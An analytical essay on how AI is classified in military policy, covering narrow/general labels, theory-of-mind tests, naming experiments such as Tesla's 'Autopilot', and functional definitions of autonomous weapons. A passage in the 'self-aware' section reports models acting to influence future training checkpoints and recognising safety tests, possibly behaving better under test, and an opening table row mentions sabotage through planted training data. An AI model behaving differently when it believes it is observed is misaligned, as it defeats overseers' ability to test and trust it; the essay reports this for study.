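| Office work | Ask Sage, a platform for US officials | Invented answers, and sabotage through planted training data |

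Showing that face recognition is biased proves nothing about AI used to schedule repairs. Similarly, an argument about Lavender, which is targeting software, doesn't automatically apply to Harpy, an autonomous weapon. Wood and colleagues think autonomous weapons raise fewer worries than targeting software about people handing over their judgement, but more about what a machine will do unsupervised.

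Wood and colleagues examine the Korean missile, whose developers trained its target recognition on more than 800,000 images. They calculate that this many images would last just over nine hours at the speed of a cinema film, and ask whether so little footage is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison isn't quite fair, since neighbouring frames of a film are almost identical and the images in a good training set are not. Testing the missile against decoys, burnt-out tanks and civilian lorries would be a better way to find out whether its training is adequate. But they are right to raise the question, and deciding whether the missile is narrow AI can't answer it.

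Their remedy is to name the kind of system, such as a large language model or a computer vision system. This helps, but their own examples show that a system's job is often more informative than its technology. Two Pentagon tools, GAMECHANGER and Ask Sage, both use language models. GAMECHANGER mainly finds relevant passages in the department's large collection of policies, and Wood and colleagues see few problems with it. Ask Sage writes reports and code and carries out tasks, and they think some problems with tools like it can't be solved. They also point out that software for analysing intelligence and software for recommending targets can make the same mistake. The mistake matters more in targeting because of what people do with the result.

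Legislators can't write a separate rule for every product, so they need classes. Wood and colleagues deliberately don't propose any. They call their list a loose one and leave the principles of classification to later work. They also set aside the circumstances in which forces use each system, though they acknowledge that these usually matter more than the system itself. For example, a Phalanx poses different risks in mid-ocean than it does beside a busy airport.

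### How narrow is "narrow"?

"Narrow" still describes Phalanx well, but not the best general-purpose models of 2026, which prove theorems, write large programs and solve ciphers that had gone unsolved for centuries. Engineers didn't have to build a separate system for each task. The models' abilities remain uneven, or "jagged", as Mollick described them to the human rights committee. Someone who expects general AI to be competent at everything can therefore deny that these models are general, while someone impressed by the ciphers may already consider them superhuman.

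Maven contains both narrow and general AI, so neither label describes the whole system. CSIS explains that developers train or adjust the image-recognition models, which find the targets, for particular jobs such as spotting vehicles. The more general language model was trained on web pages, books and computer code. Staff can ask it questions in ordinary English, have it look for patterns in thousands of detections, or use it when they process requests to share intelligence with allies.

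Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's AI office, which took over Maven in the spring, was renamed and now goes by the initials SIO. Under Trump's order, the official label "super intelligence" covers Maven's software, which draws yellow boxes around lorries.

These categories mattered little in the dispute over Claude, the Anthropic language model used in Maven. CSIS reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The two sides disagreed about what the military could do with Claude, and they didn't have to settle whether it was narrow or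 general to have that argument.

Some critics want to abandon the scale. TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* argues that it suggests a "false continuum" from real software to something like a religious belief, and likens comparing today's AI with general AI to comparing horses with unicorns. General AI has since become harder to dismiss as imaginary, because software that can handle law, chemistry and programming now exists, whatever we call it. The objection to the continuum is stronger, since Phalanx has been in service for more than 40 years without becoming any more general, and nobody expects it to.

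Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, wants to keep the scale and add a stage between narrow and general AI. He argues that to bridge the gap, a system must cover many tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for; adapt to a new task without a person redesigning or adjusting it; and change its own structure to suit the problem. Kriuk thinks large models are excellent at covering tasks but only partly able to adapt by themselves, since people still have to choose prompts and settings. He thinks they hardly change their structure at all, since a language model remains a language model even when a simple decision tree would suit the problem better.

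That distinction is useful because a commander may care a lot about coverage and not at all about structure. Kriuk's new stage is less useful. He defines it by the number of settings people have to choose, such as how fast a model learns during training, and a system fully reaches the stage when that number is zero. Assessors can count settings more easily than they can judge generality, but Kriuk accepts that no system has reached zero yet. A weapons reviewer also can't use the count to work out how often a system mistakes a bus for a tank.

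### Almost everything has limited memory

Phalanx has limited memory by Hintze's test, as a self-driving car does, because it has to track a missile over time to hit it. This puts Phalanx, a gun from 1980, one class above AlphaGo, which Hintze called reactive. The term "limited memory" fits lock-on drones even better. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes software that lets a drone "memorize an image of a target" and follow it as it moves.

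Teaching materials differ on what counts as a reactive machine. Coursera's *Types of AI*, a page for beginners that credits Hintze, classifies most machine learning models as reactive machines. Another version of the page describes limited memory machines as the ones that learn from data, which would move most of those models up to that class.

The scheme also has no class for systems with long-term memory. After describing the car, Hintze asked how people could build machines that "remember their experiences and learn how to handle new situations". An AI agent can now save notes about a job and read them weeks later, which is at least a start. But Hintze's next class requires an understanding of other minds, so an agent with ten years of notes and no understanding of what its users think would still be in the same class as a gun that discards its data on each missile after engaging it.

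### Can a language model pass for a mind reader?

Psychologists have standard tests for theory of mind, the third of Hintze's classes. The best known is the false-belief task, in which a child hears a short story. In a typical story, Anna puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a box. A child who says that Anna will look in the basket understands that she can believe something false.

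The psychologist Michal Kosinski made the first prominent claim that language models could infer what others believe in February 2023. The published study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used 40 newly written tasks, each made up of eight stories. In one story a character had a false belief, and in three close variations the belief was true. The other four stories were reversed versions of these. A model had to get all eight right to pass a task, so it was unlikely to pass by guessing. The earliest models passed none of the tasks. A version of ChatGPT from early 2023 passed 20%, and GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

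Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that the character believed the bag was full of chocolate. It seemed to recognise the type of story without following what the character could see.

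*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of tests than earlier work and compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. Further questions suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker probably knew but tended not to give a definite answer. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability being tested.

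Psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what a high score means. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists several weaknesses in the tests. A small change in wording can change the result. Models may have read the test, or many stories like it, during training. Some researchers also think that models succeed by sophisticated pattern recognition, without representing anyone's beliefs. Wood and colleagues maintain that language models have no model of the world and only generate plausible next words.

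That last view is hard to reconcile with models that handle long and unfamiliar problems, but a story about a ball in a basket doesn't refute it. The most informative tests are probably those that change the details, as Ullman did, and check whether the answers change as they should. GPT-3.5's failure in 2023 is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, but the method still works because a researcher can invent a new variation for each new model.

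In *How AI with 'nurtured consciousness' could transform warfare*, defence writers James and Brahimi (2025) cite false-belief tasks as evidence that chatbots show "the rudiments of theory of mind". They want to use such models to simulate enemy commanders. They suggest that a Chinese officer whose outlook was formed by the 1979 war with Vietnam might be cautious in mountains, and that a model trained on Chinese memoirs could anticipate this. James founded a firm that invests in military AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the idea.

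Predicting a general's plans is very different from answering a question about Anna's ball. James and Brahimi recognise that armed forces would have to compare the predictions with what adversaries actually do. That is the right test, but it is hard to run on past wars because the model's training data probably includes their outcomes. James and Brahimi also use the term "nurtured consciousness" for reasoning shaped by culture, history and trauma. They acknowledge that the term isn't standard, but many readers will take it to mean that the machine is conscious.

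### "Self-aware" has two meanings

Hintze's top class, self-aware machines, requires a machine both to form representations of itself and to be conscious. Treating these two conditions as one did little harm in 2016, when no machine seemed close to meeting either. It does more harm now, because some models reason about themselves in ways researchers can observe.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites evidence that models sometimes change their actions because of how those actions will affect future checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. In some cases the models describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

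Models also reason about whether they are being trained or tested, and they are sometimes wrong. OpenAI, citing examples from tests by the safety lab Apollo Research, observed that a model may correctly recognise a safety test but still misunderstand it, for example by concluding that it will be rewarded for obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones. Some of the reasoning was so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers found it difficult to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

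A model that reasons like this represents itself, so it meets one of Hintze's conditions. Nobody knows whether it meets the other, consciousness. Li and colleagues recommend distinguishing awareness from consciousness. They define awareness as the ability to represent and reason about one's own states, abilities and surroundings, which researchers can test. Consciousness means having a subjective point of view, and they think no convincing test for it exists.

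Li and colleagues also reject the idea of a single sequence of stages. They describe four kinds of awareness, which concern a system's own thinking, its identity and limits, other people, and its situation. A model could be good at one and poor at another. For example, it might correctly identify that it was in a test but misjudge what a colleague believed. Hintze, by contrast, treated self-awareness as an extension of theory of mind, so machines would reach it last.

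For a weapons reviewer, the testable kind of awareness is more urgent, because a system that recognises a trial may behave better there than in battle, whether or not it feels anything. The German definition of 2018 required weapons to be able to develop "self-awareness". An official applying it to a weapon that contained such a system would have to decide whether the term meant the testable kind, which the weapon might already have, or feeling, which nobody could ever verify.

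### What the schemes are good for

The contrast between specialised and general systems is real, though three steps express it poorly. Under the TechTalks article, a reader who works in AI research commented that hundreds of papers had not used the three terms together, but that the contrast between specialised and general does come up. The reader cited Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg (Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel), who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula scores an agent on how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate, then adds up the scores, giving simpler environments more weight. A chess program earns almost all its points in a small set of similar environments, while a versatile agent earns points across many different kinds. No one can calculate the full sum,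 but the formula makes generality a matter of degree, without boundaries between categories.

A reviewer can list everything Phalanx does and test each function, but can't do that for a general-purpose model, because its users keep finding new jobs for it. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer to train small, specialised models on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips inside the drone, and engineers can retrain them quickly when Russian troops change their camouflage. An officer who knows whether a product is specialised or general knows something about how to test it, what it needs to run and how it may fail.

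Beginners need a simple classification before a detailed one. The TechTalks article draws on first-hand experience of many corporate and government presentations that opened with the three categories, but its conclusion that "it never helps" seems too harsh. Someone who knows AI mainly from films learns something important from Coursera's statement that theory of mind and self-awareness are only concepts so far, even if the theory-of-mind tests have made that less clear-cut. The loop terms are just as quick to learn, and they give beginners a good starting point by directing attention to what a person does before an attack.

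An introductory classification causes trouble when people never move beyond it. A staff college could avoid this in a single lesson by teaching the schemes, then asking students to classify Phalanx, Harpy and Maven from short descriptions. The students would learn the vocabulary used in journals and briefings. They would probably also disagree about where to put Maven, and have to ask what it does.

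## Do the labels change what people believe and decide?

A poor classification does harm only if someone acts on it. An officer could learn the categories of narrow, general and super AI in an introductory lecture and never think of them again. Experiments show that the name of a system can change what people think of it, sometimes by a lot. But most of these experiments tested single names such as "algorithm" or "Autopilot" rather than whole classifications, and the participants were members of the public.

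### One system, several names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two online experiments with mostly British participants. In one of them, 622 people read a short description of a decision about an employee called Chris. Some read that his performance had been judged from recordings of his calls with customers. Others read that he had been told which machine part to check, based on data about past breakdowns. The decision-maker was "an artificial intelligence" in some copies and an algorithm, a robot or a human manager in others, but the rest of the text stayed the same. Each person saw one version and rated their trust in the decision-maker from 1 to 7:

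| Decision-maker | Judging Chris's calls | Assigning Chris a part to check |
|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the task was judging calls, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than an "artificial intelligence". That is about one standard deviation, a large effect for changing two or three words. But the statistical model got the least trust of all when the task was assigning maintenance work, so a name that helps a product in one job may hurt it in another. The job mattered more than the name. Trust in the "artificial intelligence" nearly doubled when it assigned work instead of judging someone. Only 40 to 48 people saw each version,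 so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

The other experiment gave each of 397 people one of ten terms without any context. People given "artificial intelligence" rated it as less controllable (3.52 out of 5) than people given "computer" did (4.22), and more like a person. But the term made no significant difference when people compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison led people to treat every term as "not a human". Another possible reason is that a particular task gives people something more useful to consider than the name.

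The choice of word can also change what researchers conclude. An earlier study had found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the software a "computer program" or a "robot", but people trusted it significantly less than the manager when it was called "artificial intelligence" or an "algorithm". The earlier study had also used "algorithm", so the wording can't explain all of the difference between the two studies.

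Both experiments excluded the few people who couldn't remember which term they had read. That is reasonable when testing whether wording can matter, but someone skimming a long briefing may not notice the term at all.

### What drivers thought "Autopilot" allowed

Car makers' names for driver assistance could affect safety, because a driver who overestimates a system may stop watching the road. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each driver heard only the names of two systems, chosen at random from five, and answered questions about them. All five were at Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, so they could steer and control speed but the driver had to keep monitoring the road.

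*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) gives the main figures from the survey by IIHS, a US road-safety institute. Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or lower for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

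The names also misled people about which systems allowed hands-free driving. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Yet only 27% thought hands-free driving was safe with Super Cruise, according to InsideEVs' *IIHS*.

The random assignment makes it very likely that the names caused these differences, but it doesn't show how. Many drivers had probably heard of Autopilot and knew that it was Tesla's, so they may have been responding to the company's reputation or to videos they had seen rather than to the word itself. The survey also measured drivers' opinions, not how they drove. In March 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car went under a lorry's trailer. Investigators found that Autopilot was on and had not detected his hands on the wheel, but these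 findings don't show whether a different name would have saved him.

Training may reduce such misunderstandings. In a second IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes and had to work out from the dashboard what its assistance system was doing. Most untrained volunteers struggled to recognise when the car had stopped keeping itself in lane. Many of those given a short explanation of the icons did recognise this, though they often couldn't explain why the system had stopped.

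### California's case against Tesla

Section 24011.5 of the California Vehicle Code forbids manufacturers and dealers to give a Level 2 feature a name that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car can drive itself, or that implies any other function the feature lacks. They must also give buyers a separate notice explaining what the feature can and can't do. Officials can enforce the naming rule because they can compare a name with SAE's definition of Level 2, which depends on what the driver still has to do, not on how intelligent the car seems.

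California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also took action against Tesla over advertising that began in May 2021. Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not do this when the advertisements appeared and still couldn't in December 2025. An administrative judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

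Electrek reported that the judge considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims. The judge did not find "Autopilot" unambiguously false, but thought its use followed a tradition of deliberate ambiguity that misleads customers and leaves the seller some deniability. Under the ruling, a name can therefore be misleading because of what people are likely to understand by it, even if the seller can point to another meaning.

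Tesla complied by dropping "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing, and it had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026) reported that Tesla discontinued the Autopilot feature in the US and Canada. "Supervised" is a better word because it reminds drivers that they are still responsible for the driving. Researchers could test how well it works by repeating Teoh's survey with the new name.

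Tesla also sued to overturn the finding. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company argues that the DMV presented no evidence that Californian customers were actually confused, and that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings. The objection about evidence has some force, since a survey of people who have only heard a name doesn't measure what owners believe after reading the warnings. But California's rule on names is based on what a reasonable person would believe, and a regulator that waited for proof of confusion might be unable to act until crashes had happened. No ruling on Tesla's suit seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

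Buyers who sued Tesla separately have had more difficulty. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group, because they hadn't proved that all of them saw the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware (Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). Similarly, anyone who wants to show that a classification influenced a military decision would have to establish that the decision-makers had read it.

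### Advice about enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn measured decisions instead of opinions, using a task resembling military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. After each answer, most participants received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

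People changed their answers 23% of the time. Describing the AI as well tested raised this by about 1.7 percentage points, and describing the human analyst that way had almost the same effect. Making the aircraft harder to see and shortening the time raised it by 3.5 points, about twice as much. The description of the AI mattered more to people who already trusted AI. Still, its effect was small, even though a tested system deserves more trust than an untested one, so a label such as "narrow" may do even less to change how people use a system.

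What people knew about AI beforehand made a bigger difference. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimated that people with the lowest scores followed the AI's suggestion to change their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. This would be a good reason to worry about officers who know only a three- or four-class scheme of AI. But the researchers didn't assign people to learn more or less about AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Very few people were experts, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

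Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for soldiers here, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to differ from the public. That is plausible for a ten-second task, but much less so for approving a weapon, when officers have months, test results and legal advisers.

### Does "superintelligence" work as an anchor?

The TechTalks article that criticised the narrow, general and super scale also argues that mentioning general AI or superintelligence in any explanation of AI distorts how people see existing systems. It attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information one receives. People find anchoring hard to resist even when they know about it.

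The article's evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler. They asked one group whether Mahatma Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and another whether he died before or after 140. Both numbers are absurd, but the first group then guessed that he died at 50, on average, and the second group guessed 67.

Participants in that experiment heard a number and then estimated a number of the same kind. "Superintelligence" isn't a number, and an officer who has just read about it usually has to make a choice, such as whether to trust a target detector. We also can't tell from the experiment which way the officer's judgement would move. If superintelligence worked like the number 140, it would make the detector seem more capable than it is. But it could also make the detector seem too simple by comparison to need much supervision. Major Barker's essay for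 the Canadian Forces College is consistent with the second possibility, because it left most questions of responsibility to a future with more advanced AI, but one essay can't establish the cause.

Langer and colleagues' results make it plausible that a word could have an effect like this without any numbers. Researchers could test the anchoring argument directly by asking people to estimate a detector's error rate after reading about either narrow AI alone or all three classes.

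### When an analogy decides which law applies

Lawyers often deal with a new technology by comparing it to an older one. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, lists 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" to "the new electricity", and reviews cases in which a comparison influenced policy or law. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read a description of it as a "virus", but a majority in both groups still preferred a law-and-order response.

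Maas's cases from government and the courts suggest larger effects. For over a decade, the US military described computer networks as "cyberspace", another domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas links this to the military's growing role in cybersecurity, the creation of US Cyber Command and the way lawyers apply international law to cyber operations. The metaphor probably contributed to these changes, but the Pentagon had strong reasons to defend its networks and might have set up a similar command whatever it called them.

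The influence is easier to trace in court, where a comparison can determine which rule applies. In the US, a 1996 law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A company may get some of this protection if a judge compares its chatbot to a search engine, but it may have to pay for the chatbot's false statements if the judge decides that the chatbot creates its own content. Lawyers have similarly compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and these comparisons have very different implications for whether the weapons are legal.

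A legal category can change a decision without misleading anyone. A British official in 2017 could have known exactly what a tank-hunting drone would do and still have had to call it "automated", which put it outside the government's promise. Better education about AI wouldn't have helped, because the problem was the definition.

Popular meanings can also enter the law when courts interpret it. Maas points out that courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may not be the one experts use. If a future law regulated "artificial general intelligence" without defining it, a judge might well use the meaning spread by blogs and dictionaries.

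Maas also cites a study that found policymakers tend to define AI by its likeness to people, while AI researchers more often define it by technical function. The study suggests that definitions based on human likeness may direct policymakers' attention to future threats. The influence could equally run the other way, since people who already worry about future machines may prefer definitions that describe those machines.

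Technical definitions can fail too. In the 1990s, American export controls on "high-performance computers" used thresholds that didn't account for how fast computers were improving. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without technically putting them in orbit.

### An experiment for staff colleges

None of these experiments gave officers or legislators different classifications of AI and then measured what they decided. Aiken's study of classification frameworks came closest, but it measured whether members of the public could sort systems consistently, not what they would allow those systems to do.

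Several staff colleges could run such an experiment together. Each officer would read one of four one-page introductions to AI, chosen at random. The first would explain the scale of narrow, general and super AI, and the second would explain Hintze's four types. The third would describe systems by what they do without a person. The fourth would tell the history of AI without classifying anything. Every officer would then approve or refuse the same ten proposals, such as buying a gun for a ship or letting software recommend targets.

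The proposals would have to differ in something that should affect the decision. In half the copies, for example, a program for finding tanks would mistake one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, and in the other half one in 20. Researchers would measure how much more often officers refused the worse program. If this difference was smaller among officers who had read about the three-step scale than among those who had read only the history, the scale would have made their judgement worse. Overall approval rates couldn't show this, because an introduction might make officers more cautious about every system, including good ones.

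If each officer judged ten proposals, the experiment would need at least 160 officers in each of four groups, or 640 in total. That would give roughly 1,600 judgements per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between two groups in how strongly they reacted to the error rate. Detecting an effect as small as the 1.7 points in Horowitz and Kahn's study would take more than 50,000 judgements per group, which is unrealistic, but an effect that small would also be a weak reason to rewrite a curriculum.

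Legislators would be harder to recruit, so researchers might start with the staff who write their briefings. Researchers should also have some participants decide in small groups with a technical adviser, because committees can question experts. When Lord Houghton presented his three classes to the Lords committee in 2023, a witness immediately queried them. If groups with an adviser made equally good decisions whatever they had read, giving committees better access to advisers might help more than teaching them a better classification.

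## What categories have regulators of weapons used instead?

The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the states at the UN talks have all defined autonomous weapons by what they do without a person. Officials can apply these functional definitions without deciding how intelligent a machine is, but they have to decide whether a person chose the target and whether approving a machine's choice counts as choosing.

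### The American directive

The Pentagon issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the first version, published a commentary on the revision. The first version came out two days after Human Rights Watch published its three loop terms in *Losing Humanity*. The directive's classes resemble those terms, but the drafting group must have settled on the classes well before the report appeared.

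The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version read "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that "human" had been dropped, but the 2023 text defines an operator as a person, so a second machine can't take that role.

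Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still search for possible targets, point them out, choose when to fire and guide the missile to its target.

This handles the Ukrainian lock-on drone better than the loop terms do. The drone is semi-autonomous because its pilot chose the vehicle, and it remains so if a jammer then cuts the radio link. The directive also requires that an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact not pick a new target by itself.

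The classes help to determine which weapons need a special review by senior officials:

| Class | Who selects the target | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while a person can stop it | Not if it attacks only equipment and defends a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, or protects a deployed uncrewed vehicle; otherwise yes |
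| Other autonomous | The weapon | Yes, unless it only uses non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment |

Officials including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and Human Rights Watch asked the department to limit these waivers. Weapons that skip the senior review still need testing and an ordinary legal review. Their design must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

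The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon. Its classes determine how much scrutiny a weapon gets, so a misclassified weapon may miss a review but wouldn't break a prohibition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes the view that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

A weapon's purpose matters almost as much as its autonomy. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the four-legged robot. A gun that protects the robot from enemy drones doesn't need senior review if it fires only at equipment and an operator supervises it. The same gun would need review if it targeted people. An inspector has to find out what the software can recognise, because the gun looks the same either way.

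The word "intended" in the definition of semi-autonomous weapons causes more trouble. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The senior review partly deals with this, since a semi-autonomous weapon with an autonomous mode isn't exempt. But someone still has to decide what counts as a mode. A manufacturer might deliver a drone with the ability to select its own targets locked, then unlock it in a later software update.

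In 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its autonomous weapons policy. The order came in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) to the defence secretary. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. Gallego worried that a hurried revision would shorten testing or reduce the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. It is unclear whether the department has finished the new version.

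### The Red Cross's definition and limits

The ICRC, which promotes the law of war and helps states interpret it, defines autonomous weapons by their critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. This definition can include a weapon on a crewed ship and exclude an aircraft that flies itself.

According to a position the ICRC published in May 2021, a person switches on such a weapon, and it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as the heat and shape of a tank or the signal of a certain radar. The user therefore doesn't choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

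The class is useful to a lawyer because the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike. Someone who fires a rifle at a lorry can see whether children are climbing into it, but someone who launches a weapon with a target profile has to judge in advance everything that might match the profile while the weapon is active.

The ICRC's proposed rules follow from this. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. They would allow the rest only within limits on the kind of target, the duration and area of use, the number of attacks and the situation, for example by keeping them away from civilians. People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

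Suppose a commander checks at noon that a road carries only military traffic. That judgement is still fresh if a drone attacks at five past twelve, but it may be badly out of date if the drone circles until six. The area a drone covers also grows faster than its search radius. A drone that searches within 5 kilometres of a point covers about 79 square kilometres, and one that searches within 20 kilometres covers about 1,257, so the commander has to know what is in an area 16 times as large. People can check these limits from the drone's flight time, boundaries and number of warheads, without understanding its software.

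The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) explains why the organisation wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. If an army borrows a bus to move soldiers, the bus may be a lawful target that morning but not by the afternoon, and an autonomous weapon could easily strike it after its status had changed.

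The ICRC makes a similar case against letting machines target people. Soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering are no longer lawful targets, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of hitting one of them. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and terrorists would get hold of such weapons. The proposed ban covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person.

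Those words come almost unchanged from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC doesn't credit the treaty at that point in its paper, but the ICRC worked for the mine ban in the 1990s, and the match is too specific to be a coincidence. So the category was borrowed from weapons law rather than from a popular classification of AI. States had already used the treaty's wording to decide which weapons to destroy, an advantage few AI definitions have.

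The ban would still leave many people in danger. A weapon that hunts crewed tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew, because its target profile is a tank. Germany's earlier definition excluded such weapons, but the ICRC's scheme would at least subject them to the limits on area, time and supervision.

### One paragraph at the UN

The CCW talks have moved towards the same approach. In 2023 the states gave their group of governmental experts three years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", but did not decide whether it would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it after each round of meetings.

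The *Rolling Text* (December 2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of the target in advance, or if someone can use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy objects.

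Delegations argued over the wording of the definition. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, explains that the chair had put "identify" back into the text, although some feared that it would narrow the definition. A gun that fires at anything moving in a closed area, for example, arguably doesn't identify its targets and so could fall outside the definition, even though it is more dangerous than a gun that does. The chair added the sentence about target parameters to meet that concern. Israel worried that "functionally integrated" was ambiguous and could cover too much. It welcomed a later version that referred to components that "operate together" and included the words "with lethal force", according to a United Nations transcript.

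The most important choice was whether to define a weapon by what it can do or by what its makers built it for. Another United Nations transcript shows that before the group adopted the paragraph, in den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function and had not accepted them.

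On this reading, a state can't exempt a weapon by declaring that it intends to use the weapon only under close control. This closes the gap Just Security identified in the American definition. But it makes the locked drone harder to classify, because lawyers could dispute whether a weapon is capable of something that one software update would allow.

In den Bosch also explained what it means for people to select a target themselves. If they identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen a "specific group of targets". If they tell the weapon to attack tanks, and it works out which objects in the area are tanks, they have chosen only a class of target, and the weapon is autonomous. Harpy, which searches for enemy radars, is autonomous under this distinction. The distinction will be hard to apply when a formation spreads out along 20 kilometres of road and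 mixes with other traffic, because the weapon then has to work out which vehicles belong to the formation.

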